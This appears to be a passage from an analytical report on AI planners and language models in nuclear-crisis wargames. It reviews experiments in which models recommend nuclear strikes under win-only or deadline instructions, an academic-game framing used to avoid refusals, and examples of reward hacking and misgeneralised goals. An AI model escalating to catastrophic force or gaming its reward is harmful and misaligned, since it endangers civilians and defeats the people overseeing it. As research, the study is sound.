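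AI might help find hidden weapons. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on expert workshops and concluded that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because of what adversaries believed it could do. Horowitz describes how drones might watch mobile launchers continuously while software combined data from many sensors. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing missile submarines.

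Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. A launcher that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres after half an hour, but within only about 50 square kilometres after six minutes. Faster missiles and live tracking would therefore help, but the enemy would be hiding its launchers and trying to deceive the sensors. Tracking submarines would also be difficult, because underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate. Even monitoring the passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take a very large number of sensors.

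Horowitz acknowledges that no evidence settles the question, because states have barely begun to bring recent AI into their nuclear forces. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. States that doubt theirs may be tempted to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or to give local commanders advance permission to fire. AI could also help, since faster and more reliable detection would give leaders more time to check a warning.

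In 2023 the Washington think tank CSIS ran two crisis games, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*, to test how experts react to a rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. Some knew how far the rival had adopted AI and others didn't. In the opening crisis the researchers found no statistically significant difference in strategy between the two groups, and over 60 percent of players in each combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. With so few players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both fictional rivals also had second-strike capability, so the games are weak evidence about a crisis in which one side fears that AI can find its submarines. CSIS still warns against blinding a rival's networks during a war, because that could trigger an automated nuclear response.

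According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, an advantage large enough to remove the threat of retaliation would require meeting several demanding technical conditions and may never be possible. But a rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate may, like Powell's declining state, still attack early.

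## What have AI players done when their aims and deadlines changed?

Researchers have tested how far AI players escalate by putting language models in charge of fictional countries in a crisis. Some also changed the players' goals or deadlines. Language models don't score every option as an optimizing planner does, so the results are only indirect evidence about when such a planner would escalate.

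In one of the earlier studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated to some degree. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and nuclear attacks were rare. The models are from the GPT-4 generation and are now mainly of historical interest, but the study led later researchers to expect escalation.

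### Giving one side an aim

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation but at first didn't find it. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They tried three set-ups of a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, are in a military crisis over an old border dispute.

- The players set their own agendas. They avoided war, although the game included some nuclear demonstrations.
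- The players again set their own agendas, but Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. They found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.
- Red had an explicit objective, which was to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The game went nuclear.

Adding weapons made no visible difference, but adding an aim did. Red's objective in the third set-up resembles the island planner's success-only objective, and the phrase "on its own terms" rules out most settlements that Blue might accept.

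League and Dawson played only a few games of each set-up and don't give the counts. Suppose they had played three games with an aim and three without, and only the three with an aim went nuclear. Even if the aim made no difference, randomly shuffling those six results would put all the nuclear games in one group one time in ten.

League and Dawson's game also differs from most earlier ones in at least two ways. Players in the first two set-ups had no assigned goals, and players wrote their moves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. A menu that lists nuclear strikes could make a strike seem like an ordinary move. Jensen and colleagues have some evidence on this from their benchmark of nuclear decisions. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation.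 Across all the topics tested, models proposed 40 alternatives, and only one included a nuclear element. Most combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed menu may therefore miss some conditional restraint, but it doesn't seem to miss much else.

### Told to win, with no retaliation to fear

A larger experiment gave models something close to the success-only objective. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in a board game about a scarce resource. Each round, Alpha and its rival Beta choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, and level 10 is a nuclear launch. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta can't retaliate. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance and asked each model to decide only the tenth and last. Touchent told the models that Alpha's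 leadership expected them to "WIN" and did not mention civilians or any other harm.

The table shows how often six of the models launched when the instructions were in English, out of 30 runs in each position.

| Model | Alpha losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Alpha winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
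| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The last column tests step 4 of the escalation argument, the claim that a larger plan almost always has something to add. Alpha was going to win that game anyway, so a launch could only remove the remaining doubt. GPT-5.2 launched every time, and so did models from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek. In one run, Claude Sonnet gave the same reason as the argument: "Launching eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk."

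Claude Opus behaved more like a planner that counts launching as bad in itself. A launch can add at most nearly the full value of victory when Alpha is losing, perhaps half of it when the sides are level, and almost nothing when Alpha is winning. A planner whose penalty for launching was between half the value of victory and all of it would therefore launch only when losing, which is roughly what Opus did. GPT-5.2's answers fit a penalty of zero. Haiku's fit no fixed penalty, since it launched more often when the sides were level than when Alpha was losing. Opus's true launch rate may be above zero even where it never launched, because a model that launches 10 percent of the time would still produce no launches in 30 runs about 4 percent of the time.

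Touchent's instructions set no penalty for the harm a launch would do, so the models that held back must have taken it into account on their own. In the 30 English runs in which Sonnet advised a winning Alpha, 13 contained words about morality, human life or disproportion. Only one of those 13 ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 without such words. Touchent can't tell whether the words influenced the decision or just accompanied it. Either way, a commander whose order didn't mention the harm could not count on a language model to consider it.

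The language the model reasoned in also affected how often it launched, even though the aim and the risks stayed the same. With Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs with English instructions and in none with Japanese ones. Adding a line that told it to reason only in English raised the rate with English instructions to 93 percent. Changing "English" to "Japanese" in that line lowered the rate to 37 percent, with the rest of the instructions still in English.

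Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because some models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. This makes the experiment artificial, since a model that launches in a game may still refuse to recommend a launch to a real government.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, puts models under time pressure in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 moves. Payne rated the moves from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions of them.

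Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. The table counts wins only in games between different models.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, median of its highest move in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, games won | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
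| Gemini 3 Flash, games won | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

A move rated 175 deploys tactical nuclear weapons near the front, 850 threatens the enemy's major cities, 950 is a last warning before a strategic strike, and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. In two games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, and a rule that occasionally makes a nuclear move more extreme raised both to 1,000. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose 1,000, which it did once.

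One game shows how the deadline affected GPT-5.2. The two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind in the last turn. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won with a tactical nuclear strike. A losing planner has reason to gamble like this if all failures score the same.

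The average rating of GPT-5.2's moves rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with deadlines, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Claude and Gemini were already escalating without a deadline, so there was less room for one to change their behaviour.

It is also hard to say how much of GPT-5.2's change came from the deadline, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and the rise of a rival power. In one scenario with a deadline, Payne told the players that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the player's government, and the briefing included the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the story.

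GPT-5.2's highest moves in each scenario give a rough idea of how much deadlines and more frightening stories each matter. In the open-ended games, these moves ranged from 125 to 450. In the mineral race, which has a deadline but no threat to the country's survival, they ranged from 450 to 725. In the other scenarios with deadlines, they ranged from 725 to 1,000. The deadline therefore probably explains some of the rise and the more frightening stories the rest, but each range comes from only a few games.

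### What the rules of the game rewarded

Payne's rules also reward escalation. The side with the higher-rated move gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two moves, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Nuclear fighting does weaken both armies, and a turn of all-out nuclear war can reduce their conventional forces by as much as 70 percent. But civilian deaths don't count towards victory, and the only penalty for mutual destruction is that the game ends if both sides choose strategic nuclear war in the same turn. Payne's game therefore comes close to the island example's assumption that larger plans are more likely to succeed.

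In one of Payne's most quoted results, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest move any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of moves. But under the territory rule, a concession loses ground unless the other side concedes at least as much. No game could end in a negotiated settlement, and in several scenarios Payne told the players that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack elsewhere. Since conceding would hurt a player and gain it nothing, the result is little evidence of how the models would behave if a concession could bring peace.

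Nuclear moves also usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents stepped down after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 percent of those rated 450 or more, the level at which nuclear strikes begin. A narrower count of 28 moves at that level, in an appendix, gives 14 percent. Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance may explain part of this, because a player that stepped down lost territory and had no guarantee that its opponent would stop.

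According to Payne, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. That figure includes any move rated 450 or above, and two of those moves are threats to launch, so it may slightly overstate actual use. The single exception, a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself, shows that the rules did not force escalation, although they rewarded it. Neither copy went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and one slowly lost territory for 40 turns without responding drastically.

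### Changing only the end date

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolated the effect of telling models when a game would end. In each period, each model in a pair of identical models chose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as either attacked, and otherwise after ten periods. In the basic version, the instructions said that the number of periods was unknown. Another version differed only in saying that there were exactly ten. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played every version 20 times.

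| Version | Games that ended in war, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Unknown number of periods | 52 |
| Exactly ten periods, known to both players | 80 |
| Unknown number, with three players | 65 |
| Unknown number, with public messages | 34 |

In these runs, war always broke out when the players were told when the game would end. In their written reasoning, they often worked backwards from the last period, as the theory of repeated games predicts. The theory also predicts that both sides will attack immediately, but these players kept the peace for 1.7 periods on average before a war. In the basic version, wars almost always began in the first period. Messages made war less common even though they weren't binding.

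The high rate of war in the basic version is partly due to the instructions. Chupilkin told the players that the best outcome was to attack while the other side did nothing, and the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. An attack also ended the game, so nobody could punish it later, which removed the main reason to hold back as long as the other side did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models respond to a known ending, but weak evidence of how often they would go to war in a richer setting. Its time limit also differs from Payne's, because Chupilkin's players knew which round was the last but had nothing to win by a particular date.

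### Adding a sentence to the same scenario

Jensen and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, but their questions were more like a policy adviser's work than a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and eight models recommended a course of action for a nuclear-armed state in each. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Almost all of these answers chose threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

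Some versions of each scenario added sentences saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. Because the sentences always appeared together, the experiment can't show whether the threat to survival or the mention of a strike caused the increase. In terms of the island example, the first raises the value of winning and the second adds an option.

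Changing which state the model advised had a larger effect. Across the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because real states have different nuclear policies. Models advising China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also tested in Touchent's experiment. With English instructions and Alpha already winning, they launched in 100, 53 and 100 percent of runs, respectively. When advising real countries in the other experiment, each recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Touchent told the models to win, ruled out retaliation and presented the decision as a game. Either set of results alone would give a misleading picture of how these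 models behave in general.

### Game objective, training text or trained-in restraint?

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objective rather than from the models. Their third set-up fits this, as do Touchent's results and the rewards in Payne's rules. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, because different models behave very differently under the same rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

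Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training text as a possible cause of escalation. The best-known writing on nuclear strategy, by authors such as Schelling and Herman Kahn, is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. There is much less about how to end a nuclear war or keep a conventional one from becoming nuclear. A model trained on this literature would have many examples of escalatory reasoning to draw on. Touchent's language effect is consistent with this, since Japanese and English texts about nuclear weapons differ. So is League and Dawson's finding that, in a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. But if the training text alone caused escalation, their models should also have escalated in the two set-ups without an assigned aim.

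Payne suggests that a model like GPT-5.2 may have a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome, because developers train models on human ratings of their answers and raters tend to prefer cautious ones. Even GPT-5.2's most extreme choices showed some caution, since it limited one series of nuclear strikes to military targets in the disputed area. Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that, among the models Rivera and colleagues tested, the one that escalated most was the only one without this kind of training. Payne admits that outsiders can't prove the link between training and restraint, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training.

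These explanations are compatible. A model could learn its moves from strategic writing, become reluctant to use the violent ones through later training, and use them anyway when its aim and deadline make restraint look certain to end in defeat. That would fit most of the results so far, but an explanation with this many causes could fit almost any result.

League and Dawson propose a test that could separate some of them. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, so that developer updates couldn't affect the results. The researchers would vary whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they set their own goals or receive them from the game. League and Dawson estimate the test would take a few hundred runs.

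Three hundred runs would be enough to find large effects. Each of the four combinations would get 75 runs, so a comparison between assigned and self-chosen goals would have 150 on each side. If about half of all games went nuclear, the test would detect a difference of 16 percentage points four times out of five. It could show whether a menu makes an assigned goal more dangerous only if the goal's effect differed by about 32 points between the two formats, so it would miss small interactions.

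A simpler intervention, changing the model's instructions, already has some support. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words to its roughly 1,800-word instructions. Asking the model to think privately before each move about how to reduce the risk of escalation lowered its average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered the score by 28 percent, and giving it a summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 percent. Making the model's answers less random also lowered the score by up to 48 percent, which suggests that some of the escalation was due to chance.

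Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment measured escalation but not whether the countries achieved their aims, so the restrained players may have given up more. A ministry choosing a planner would want to know both. Elbaum and Panter also tested only one model, which they chose because they expected it to be hard to restrain, and ran only ten simulations of each version of the experiment.

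### What language models can show about optimizers

An optimizing planner with a fixed objective and fixed information gives the same answer every time, unless two plans tie for the highest score. Language models often give different answers to the same question. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, a model gave the same answer in all five runs only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Full agreement across runs ranged from 25 percent of cases for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. Although Gemini was the most consistent model, it also recommended nuclear use most often.

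In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its deteriorating position accurately and then chose restraint anyway. A planner scored only on territory would have escalated, since the rules rewarded escalation. GPT-5.2's restraint is therefore no evidence that an optimizer scored that way would hold back. When the rules reward escalation, a language model's escalation is equally poor evidence for the escalation argument, because any competent player might escalate in such a game.

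The success-only planner's choice can be calculated without an experiment. The experiments test whether a language model treats the aim it receives as its whole objective. Touchent's results suggest that this varies greatly between models and even with the language they reason in. If a ministry writes a bare aim into the instructions, its choice of supplier could matter as much as its choice of aim.

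Researchers could test how closely a model resembles an optimizer by comparing its moves with the best possible ones. For this comparison, League and Dawson suggest using games simple enough to solve mathematically, or policies that a separate program has learned through reinforcement learning. Repeating a game a thousand times with one model wouldn't help, since that only measures the model's bias more precisely. Panda and Reddie add that games between models aren't reliable evidence of how human leaders would act. League and Dawson agree, but they expect teams of humans and AI systems to make more of these decisions, and think their judgment is worth studying for its own sake.

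None of these experiments had a model search through thousands of plans for the one with the highest score, which is the part of an optimizing planner that worries people most. The players chose from a menu or from a few ideas of their own. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about a system in which other software ranks a model's proposals and could pick the one in a hundred that escalates.

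## Which objectives does the escalation worry apply to?

The escalation argument applies to some objectives but not others, and reading an objective is usually enough to tell whether it applies. Five questions cover most of the differences.

1. Does the objective count every large cost, including rare catastrophes?
2. Can the planner complete the aim, and is the last point of probability worth only a limited amount?
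3. Does the objective score catastrophe worse than defeat, and by enough?
4. When does the score stop, and is there a deadline for winning?
5. How does the planner correct uncertain forecasts?

### What each question looks for

A cost can appear in a formula and still count for almost nothing. COA-Bench scores plans by q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r, which includes effectiveness, cost and risk. Suppose someone used it for the island, with the chance of success as e, the war cost divided by 100 as c, and the chance of nuclear war as r. A certain nuclear war would lower a plan's score by 0.2, the same as a fall of 40 percentage points in the chance of success. The formula therefore treats nuclear war as a loss of 40 points instead of 5,000. Mainland strikes score 0.371 and local defence scores 0.370, so the planner strikes. (The benchmark's own r is a general measure of risk.)

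Rounding can also remove the risk of nuclear war from the calculation. No plan can add more than 20 points of success to local defence, and a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war cancels all 20. Software that rounded risks to the nearest whole percent would show 0.4 percent as zero.

A reviewer can answer the second question by asking how much harm or risk the planner would accept to raise the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent. If the island is worth 100 points, that last percentage point is worth 1 point, which equals the expected loss from a 1 in 5,000 chance of nuclear war. A planner that values only success would accept any harm or risk to gain it. A planner told to weaken the enemy never reaches the last percentage point, because it can always do more damage.

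The planner defends locally only if nuclear war scores much worse than defeat. Suppose nuclear war subtracts some multiple of the island's value from the score, and war costs are left out. The planner chooses the disarming attack if that multiple is below about 0.4, the mainland strikes if it is between 0.4 and 5.3, and local defense only if it is above 5.3. A designer who scored nuclear war as twice as bad as losing the island would therefore still get strikes on the mainland. The government's own figure is 50 times the island's value.

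The fourth question covers two dates because a horizon and a deadline have different effects. A planner that counts its losses defends the island locally at any horizon up to 62 years, while a deadline can push a losing planner into a gamble. The date when the planner stops counting losses also matters. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, gives the example of NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. The military result was never in doubt, and he expects a decision-support system would have confirmed it. Libya then fell apart politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. The intervention would have been scored a success if scoring had ended when the Gaddafi regime fell.

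The fifth question matters because forecasts of war are often badly wrong. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely predicted that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine. Renic adds that morale, will and luck cannot be reduced to percentages. This is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast, but a planner can allow for it by correcting its estimates more heavily. In the earlier example, all 100 ways to escalate were worse than doing nothing, but large errors could make the best-looking one appear to be worth about +45. Combining that estimate with past experience would lower it to about −3. Correction can restrain even a success-only planner if it puts the mainland strikes and the disarming attack each below a 0.80 chance of success and leaves local defence at 0.80.

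A routine exercise could miss most of these faults. A missing nuclear term made no difference when the island was worth 100 but changed the planner's choice when it was worth 500. Scoring catastrophe the same as defeat matters most when the planner is losing, a deadline matters when it is close, and uncorrected forecasts matter when the planner searches many plans. To find the faults, officers have to test the planner with high stakes and in each of these other situations.

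### The island planner under nine objectives

The table gives nine objectives the same four plans, with the same estimates.

| Objective | Plan chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of success | Disarming attack | It has the highest chance, 0.95, and nothing else counts. |
| Highest chance of success, with losses used only to break ties | Disarming attack | No two plans tie, so the losses never matter. |
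| Success weighed against every loss | Local defence | It scores 65, against 58 for negotiation and −35 for the mainland strikes. |
| The COA-Bench formula, with r as the chance of nuclear war | Mainland strikes | The formula counts nuclear war as a loss of only 40 points. |
| Highest chance of success, with nuclear risk capped at 0.5 percent | Local defence | Both larger plans break the cap, and negotiation is less likely to succeed. |
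| Highest chance of success, with nuclear risk capped at 5 percent | Mainland strikes | Only the disarming attack breaks the cap. |
| Cheapest plan with at least a 0.75 chance of success | Local defence | Three plans pass, and this one has the lowest war cost. |
| Cheapest plan with at least a 0.90 chance of success | Mainland strikes | Local defence fails the standard, and the strikes cost less than the disarming attack. |
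| Weaken the enemy as far as possible | Disarming attack, then further attacks | Every base or depot destroyed adds to the score, so there is no stopping point. |

The type of objective isn't always enough to predict the planner's choice. Under a cap on risk, the planner defends locally at one level of the cap and attacks the mainland at another, and the same is true of a required standard. The official who sets the cap or standard may not know the level at which the planner's choice changes.

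### Caps on nuclear risk

A cap on risk is politically attractive because it lets a government avoid saying how many lost islands would be as bad as a nuclear war. The 0.5 percent cap fits this government's values. Local defence already carries a 0.1 percent risk, and another 0.4 percentage points of risk would cancel everything a larger plan could add. A plan above 0.5 percent therefore can't be better than local defence unless the fighting itself does less harm. The 5 percent cap doesn't fit those values, because it allows an expected loss of up to 250 points for an island worth 100.

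A planner that maximizes the chance of success under a cap on nuclear risk ignores any risk below the cap. Suppose a variant of local defence has a 0.805 chance of success and a 0.4 percent chance of nuclear war. Compared with the original plan, it adds half a percentage point to the chance of success and 15 points to the expected loss. The planner chooses the variant because it meets the cap and is slightly more likely to succeed. Designers can prevent this by subtracting the losses from the score as well as capping the risk.

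The cap also applies to an estimate of the risk, since nobody knows the true figure. If the planner estimated the nuclear risk of the mainland strikes at 0.4 percent instead of 2 percent, the 0.5 percent cap would allow them and the planner would strike. With the same mistaken estimate, a planner that weighed success against every loss would score the strikes at 45 and still choose local defense, which scores 65. The capped planner makes the wrong decision as soon as its mistaken estimate falls below the cap, whereas the weighted score leaves some room for error.

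Searching over many plans makes this worse. Suppose each plan carries a true nuclear risk of 2 percent, and the planner's estimates are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction (log-normal errors, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 3.2). Each plan then has an 11 percent chance of appearing to meet the 0.5 percent cap. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan appears to meet it is 70 percent with ten plans and over 99 percent with 50. A planner that looks for the highest chance of success under the cap will tend to find dangerous plans whose risk it has underestimated. The cap should therefore apply to a corrected estimate, or to one from a separate team.

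Capping the risk of each decision doesn't cap the risk of the whole war. Twenty decisions that each carry a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war together carry a 9.5 percent risk. A cap on the whole campaign avoids this, but the enemy's behaviour may raise the total risk above the cap whatever the planner does, and then no plan would pass. Designers could instead cap only the risk that the planner adds, measured against some default such as holding its positions. They would have to fix that default at the start of the war, because if the planner measured each new step against the current level of danger, it could escalate a long way in small steps that each met the cap.

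### How real orders are worded

Commanders don't write their objectives as formulas. The U.S. Army's 2012 manual on command relies on orders that enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent", which leaves many of the details to subordinates. According to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the revised manual defines command and control as exercising authority over forces "in the accomplishment of a mission" and treats mission accomplishment as the common goal of all military activities. A planner that took this goal literally as its objective would be the success-only planner. The Army wrote the manual for officers, who also know the law, their government's policy and what their superiors would never forgive, whereas software that ranks plans by a formula uses only what the formula contains.

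According to an article in Small Wars Journal, a commander's intent consists of an expanded purpose, which explains how the operation serves the wider force; key tasks, which the force must do as a whole; and an end state, which is the desired future condition. The article also says many commanders struggle to write effective statements of intent. American planning staffs take terms like these from official doctrine, which the U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) treats as the authority on planning. A contractor turning an order into software would have to convert the same terms into a score.

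The next table does this for some invented orders, and it assumes that the software reads each one literally.

| Wording | What it amounts to | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| "End state: the island is in our hands." | Highest chance of success | Disarming attack |
| "End state: the enemy can no longer threaten the island." | Weaken the enemy as far as possible | Disarming attack, then further attacks |
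| "Hold the island with high confidence at the lowest cost." | A required standard, cheapest plan first | Local defence if "high" means 0.75, mainland strikes if it means 0.90 |
| "Avoid undue risk of nuclear war." | Highest chance of success under a cap that nobody has stated | Local defence at 0.5 percent, mainland strikes at 5 percent |
| "No attacks on the enemy's mainland." | Highest chance of success with some acts banned | Local defence |

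An end state is usually a limited aim, since a force can stop once it reaches that state. But none of the invented end states specifies acceptable losses or a deadline, so they answer only part of the second question and none of the others. "The enemy can no longer threaten the island" sounds defensive but is the most dangerous of them, because an enemy with any forces left is still some threat.

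Key tasks are risky for a different reason. An order to suppress the enemy's radars serves the end state, and an officer would stop once the radars no longer mattered. Software that scored the task separately from the end state would keep attacking as long as any radars remained. Renic argues that in Vietnam the United States made the enemy body count its preferred measure of victory and dismissed the central role of Vietnamese history and culture in the conflict. There is no body count at which a war is complete, so a planner scored on body count belongs in the last row of the table of objectives.

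The expanded purpose can restrain or widen a plan. If the purpose of holding the island is to keep a shipping route open, an officer may see that a ceasefire would also achieve that. A purpose such as "lasting security in the region" can widen the plan because it may never be fully achieved.

Renic also points out that there is no universal scale of military success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The choice among these definitions can matter more than the design of the score. Suppose the island's government defines success as the state's survival, and only a nuclear war would end the state. Negotiation then has a 100 percent chance of success, local defence 99.9 percent and the disarming attack 85 percent. The success-only planner, which chose the disarming attack when success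 meant holding the island, now negotiates. It would also give up the island to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear war, even though the government was fighting to keep the island.

Renic considers what a just peace is, and what should be sacrificed for it, to be moral and political questions, and he fears that software will make them look technical. The five questions can't determine how much an island is worth, but a government can use them to see whether its order leaves that value open. If it does, the software's designers will set the value, or it will depend on an accidental default.

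### Rules of engagement and what they leave open

Rules of engagement restrict when, where and against what soldiers may use force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) sets out policies and procedures for American commanders worldwide. These rules put some targets and places off limits, but they don't explain how to carry out a mission, and they never limit self-defence. Troops usually get a short version, often on a pocket card, which they can supplement with their training and a sergeant's guidance. An AI planner might have only the short version.

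Such rules ban particular acts but leave the planner's objective, and therefore its scores for the remaining plans, unchanged. If its top plan is banned, the planner chooses the one with the next-highest score, which need not be safer.

Suppose the disarming attack is unavailable and the planner has one new option, a cyberattack on the network that controls the enemy's air defences. The same network carries the enemy's warnings of nuclear attack. The cyberattack has an 89 percent chance of holding the island and a 6 percent chance of causing nuclear war, because an enemy that loses its warning system may fear that a nuclear attack is coming. A success-only planner strikes the mainland bases instead, because that has a 90 percent chance of success. It also has a 2 percent chance of causing nuclear war. If the government bans attacks on mainland bases, the planner switches to the cyberattack,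 which raises the nuclear risk from 2 to 6 percent.

The same ban does no harm when the planner counts every loss. The cyberattack would lower its score by 300 points through expected nuclear losses alone, so it defends locally with or without the ban. Bans therefore work better as a supplement to an objective that already counts the harm than on a planner that counts only success, which is where people most want them.

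A government could try to close the gap by banning more acts, but a planner that searches widely may find one that nobody thought to ban. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes suggests the same problem, since the machine in their model uses up whatever its objective leaves out. Bans on the planner's own acts also don't cover the enemy's acts. A rule against using nuclear weapons first would allow the disarming attack, whose 15 percent chance of nuclear war could come entirely from the enemy's decision to launch. The government could instead restrict outcomes, for example by forbidding any plan that raises the chance of nuclear war above a set level, but that rule is a cap and has the problems that caps have.

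The exception for self-defence creates another opening. American infantry in Afghanistan needed to see a hostile act or signs of hostile intent before they could fire. If a planner judges hostile intent itself, it can raise its score by wrongly finding hostile intent whenever that finding permits a strike that scores well. Training the system on the results would reinforce those errors. People or software with nothing to gain from the strike should make the judgement.

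Renic discusses a more general rule, the philosopher Daniel Brunstetter's "presumption against escalation", as a guide to the use of limited force. A designer could write this into an objective by requiring an escalatory plan to beat the restrained one by some margin. With the 100 escalatory plans that were each truly worth −5, a margin of about 31 points had the same effect as the full statistical correction. The presumption would then be a crude correction for overconfidence that a commander can understand without statistics.

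### Objectives that a system has learned

The five questions are harder to apply to a system whose objective nobody wrote down than to a formula. Two kinds of system matter here. A language model uses what it learned about people to fill in what an order leaves out. A system trained by reinforcement learning to win simulated wars learns whatever behaviour its reward encourages.

Thorstad, following the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. A model ordered to hold the island might not need to be told that nuclear war is worse than losing it. He also expects mistaken goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as happens with people.

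Thorstad's examples of mistaken goals come from simpler systems trained by reward. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's top when the agent let go. It turned the red block on end and let it fall. Similarly, a war planner rewarded for detecting few enemy missiles could turn off its radars.

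In those cases the reward itself was wrong, and the five questions might have caught the error. Other agents learned the wrong goal from a sensible reward. One, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, then cut down every tree in new places. A planner trained in wargames where destroying radars nearly always came before victory might make destroying radars its goal. A reviewer who read only its reward would miss this, because the reward would describe a limited aim and count every loss.

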